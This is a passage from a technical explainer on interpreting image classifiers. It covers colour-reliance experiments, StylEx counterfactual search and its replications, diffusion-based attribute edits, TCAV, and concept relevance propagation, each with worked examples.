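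The new colour may also make the object unlike anything in the training images. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* lists the effect of swapping colour channels for individual ImageNet classes. All 31 redbones (a reddish-brown dog) and all 28 potpies that the network had recognised lost their label. The network may rely on brown, or it may fail on dogs in a colour that no dog has. Zebras were among the least affected, but swapping channels does not change black, white or grey pixels, so the test hardly altered the animals. Changing an object from one ordinary colour to another, such as turning a red car green, avoids both problems.

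### How much image classifiers rely on colour

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on the ImageNet validation images. It fell from 73.9% in colour to 62.4% in greyscale. When they rotated every hue in the image by the same angle, accuracy averaged 61.8% over ten angles. One of the ten was no rotation, so the nine real rotations averaged about 60.5%. These edits change the colour of the grass and the sky as well as the object, so the drops do not measure the effect of the object's colour alone.

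The greyscale test also passed a check that several saliency methods failed in the earlier experiment on lightness. Kihara and colleagues trained a second network partly to imitate one that received only greyscale images. This second network should rely less on colour, and its accuracy fell by 5.1 points in greyscale instead of 11.5. Training on images with altered textures roughly doubled a network's preference for shape over texture but left its greyscale accuracy at 62.5%. A network can therefore rely more on shape and still depend on colour about as much as before.

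Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found much less reliance on colour. In greyscale, a standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its original accuracy, a CLIP vision transformer kept 98%, and people kept 99.9%, whereas the ResNet-34 above kept only 84%. The difference is probably due mostly to the task. Burgert and colleagues used 16 broad categories and mainly pictures that a ResNet-50 recognised with confidence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds, and telling a redbone from another hound requires more colour information than recognising a dog.

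Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets that Burgert and colleagues tested. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell almost to zero when they suppressed shape and texture and left only colour. Colour thus contributes to many classifications but is rarely enough on its own. Singh and colleagues found in 2020 that reliance on colour varied more between datasets than between network designs, and that networks trained from scratch relied on it more than pretrained ones.

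### Searching for properties with StylEx

A recolouring test covers only a property that someone has thought of. StylEx, the method that Lang and colleagues introduced in *Explaining in Style*, searches for properties automatically. It builds on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In the version used here, StyleGAN2, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the picture, and a single coordinate often controls one recognisable property. The method works as follows:

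1. Train an encoder, which turns a photograph into a short list of numbers, together with a generator, which rebuilds the photograph from that list and the classifier's output.
2. During training, penalise visible differences between the photograph and the rebuilt image, and also any difference in the classifier's output for the two.
3. Take images that the classifier does not assign to class y. Shift each style coordinate up and down, and record how the score for y changes.
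4. Keep the coordinate with the largest average effect, set aside the images on which it had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.
5. Show each coordinate as a pair of images, before and after the shift, with the classifier's probabilities.

Setting images aside in step 4 keeps the list from filling with near-duplicates. Suppose that for three cat images, coordinate A raises the "dog" score by 2, 2 and 0, B by 1.9, 1.9 and 0, and C by 0, 0 and 1. A comes first. B has the second-largest average, but both images it affects have now been set aside, so C comes next.

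These pairs can show properties that a heatmap can't. For a cat, one pair might show larger pupils and another an open mouth, each with the change it causes in the probability of "dog". Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, stress that the method explains a classifier and not reality. If glasses make the classifier more likely to call a face "old", that may only reflect its training data.

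The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates changed the classifier's answer on 1,000 random images. The last column is for a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
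| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% |

Including the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinas. Without it, the generator produced only retinal images that were classified as healthy, so no coordinate could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing the classification of 94% of the images took 40 coordinates.

In the user study, participants watched two animations of one coordinate, then chose which of two other animations showed the same coordinate. They were right 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described each change in up to four words, and all of them used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier.

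These results show that people can recognise the properties and tell them apart, but not that the property they name is the one that changed the score. If two properties often occur together in the generator's training photographs, a single coordinate may control both. Suppose red objects in those photographs are usually glossy, and the classifier responds only to gloss. A coordinate that turns a glossy red object into a matt green one would lower the score. Every participant might describe the change as "colour", and their agreement would be counted as a success. Recolouring the object without changing its gloss would reveal the mistake, because the score would stay the same.

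### What the replications confirmed

In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues rebuilt StylEx in different software. Lang and colleagues had released only one trained model, for perceived age, and could not share their training code. With the released weights, the rebuilt version found the same top four properties: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. This confirms that the search works as described, but it doesn't show whether the search would find the same four with a newly trained generator.

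They also repeated both parts of the user study with 30 people each. Participants identified the right animation 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age, close to the original results. Their descriptions of some coordinates varied more. For one coordinate, 37% of the descriptions included "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light", so people did not agree on whether the skin or the lighting had changed. A classifier that responds to skin colour raises different concerns from one that responds to lighting.

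They could not reproduce the results for the other classifiers or test the benefit of including the classifier in training. The original training took about a week on eight graphics processors. Their own small model, for handwritten eights and nines, learned to rebuild images, but the classifier included in its training always output "8", so the generator could learn nothing from it.

van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a second replication with the same title, trained models on three datasets at low resolution and tested them with 54 people. Their results support the original claims, although people could identify the properties only "to a certain degree", and the poorer images rule out a direct comparison. They also found that image quality fell as they changed more properties at once. This is a reason for caution about the cats and dogs, because a classifier that changes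 its answer after 40 edits may partly be responding to a badly generated picture.

### Edits by diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, can make many edits from written instructions, without a new generator for each classifier. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite a caption, changing, for example, an object's material. A diffusion model then redraws the object within its original outline. Because the user states the property in words, the result needs no interpretation, provided that the edit changed that property and nothing else.

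That condition often fails. *ObjectCompose* (2024) shows pictures in which an earlier method, LANCE, altered the object as well as the background it was meant to change. A drop in the class score could then come from either change. As a control, the paper on attribute editing measured how much the diffusion process disturbs the results by itself, and found the disturbance negligible compared with the effect of the edited attributes. The models tested there outline objects instead of classifying images, so anyone who edits images for a classifier should repeat the control by regenerating each photograph with its caption unchanged.

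*CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of a change, such as snow or a cartoon style, and measures classifiers' accuracy at each level. Within the ResNet family, larger networks lost less accuracy on average. Varying the strength of an edit also helps explain single decisions, because it shows whether a score declines steadily, drops suddenly, or falls and then recovers. A single before-and-after pair would not show this.

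### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs no edited images. The user names a concept, such as "striped" or "red", and supplies examples of it:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't.
2. Run them all through the network and record the outputs of one hidden layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of outputs. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector v.
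4. For each picture of the class under study, calculate the derivative of the class score along v, which is ∇_h S · v, where h stands for the hidden layer's outputs.
5. Report the share of pictures for which the derivative is positive.

A 90% result for "striped" and "zebra" means that, for nine in ten zebra pictures, moving the hidden layer's activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Even a meaningless direction will sometimes give a high percentage, so users should repeat the procedure with sets of random pictures in place of the concept pictures.

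TCAV can distinguish the two classifiers that had identical pixel maps for a red object, one based on the red value and the other on the brightest channel. If we ignore blue, both networks can have the hidden units u₁ = r and u₂ = ReLU(g − r), with the first classifier scoring u₁ and the second u₁ + u₂. A red object gives hidden values of (1, 0) and a green one (0, 1), so the unit vector from red towards green is (−0.71, 0.71). Along it, the first score has a derivative of −0.71 and the second a derivative of 0, which correctly indicates that only the first classifier needs red. This result depends heavily on the choice of layer, since the same calculation on the pixels gives −0.71 for both classifiers.

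TCAV can give misleading results if two properties vary together in the examples. Suppose one hidden unit measures redness and another gloss, and the score depends only on gloss. If all the red examples are glossy and the others are neither red nor glossy, the vector is (0.71, 0.71). The derivative is then 0.71 for every picture, so TCAV gives 100% for "red". Examples in which redness and gloss vary independently would give the vector (1, 0) and a derivative of 0.

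Even with good examples, TCAV counts only how often a derivative is positive, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. The derivative is also local, so saturation can make it zero, as in gradient maps. And TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, so it can't identify others that the classifier uses.

Finding a direction for a concept doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept either. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) recoloured single objects and then reconstructed the images from successive stages of a vision transformer. The changed colours were visible in the reconstructions from every stage, so a vector for "red" should be easy to find in such a network. But only the derivative of the class score along that vector bears on whether the score depends on red.

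### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation shows which hidden features contributed to a class score and where in the image they did so. It starts like layer-wise relevance propagation, by passing the class score back from the output, but stops at a chosen hidden layer. There the user selects one feature, sets the relevance of all the others to zero and continues back to the pixels, which produces a map of where that feature contributed to the score. To find out what the feature responds to, the user looks at the pictures in which it received the most relevance, drawn from a large collection.

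Suppose a classifier gives a red car a score of 1, with 0.7 attributed to a feature whose example pictures all show red things and 0.3 to a feature for wheels. In another classifier, the 0.7 might belong to a feature whose examples are all glossy. Ordinary relevance maps of the two classifiers could look the same, because they add up the maps of the separate features. The separate maps and their examples suggest that the first classifier responds to colour and the second to gloss.

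The method needs access to the network's internals and a collection of pictures, but no labelled concepts. People still have to name each feature, and may get it wrong. If the examples are strawberries, tomatoes and red traffic lights, the feature may respond to red, to roundness or only to both together. Recolouring one of the examples and measuring the feature's output again would help to show which.

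Relevance also describes only the features that are active in the given picture. In the two-unit networks above, a red object activates only u₁, so relevance assigns each classifier's whole score to the feature for red. For the classifier that uses the brightest channel, a reader would wrongly conclude that the object has to be red, because the map doesn't show that u₂ would supply the score if the object were green.
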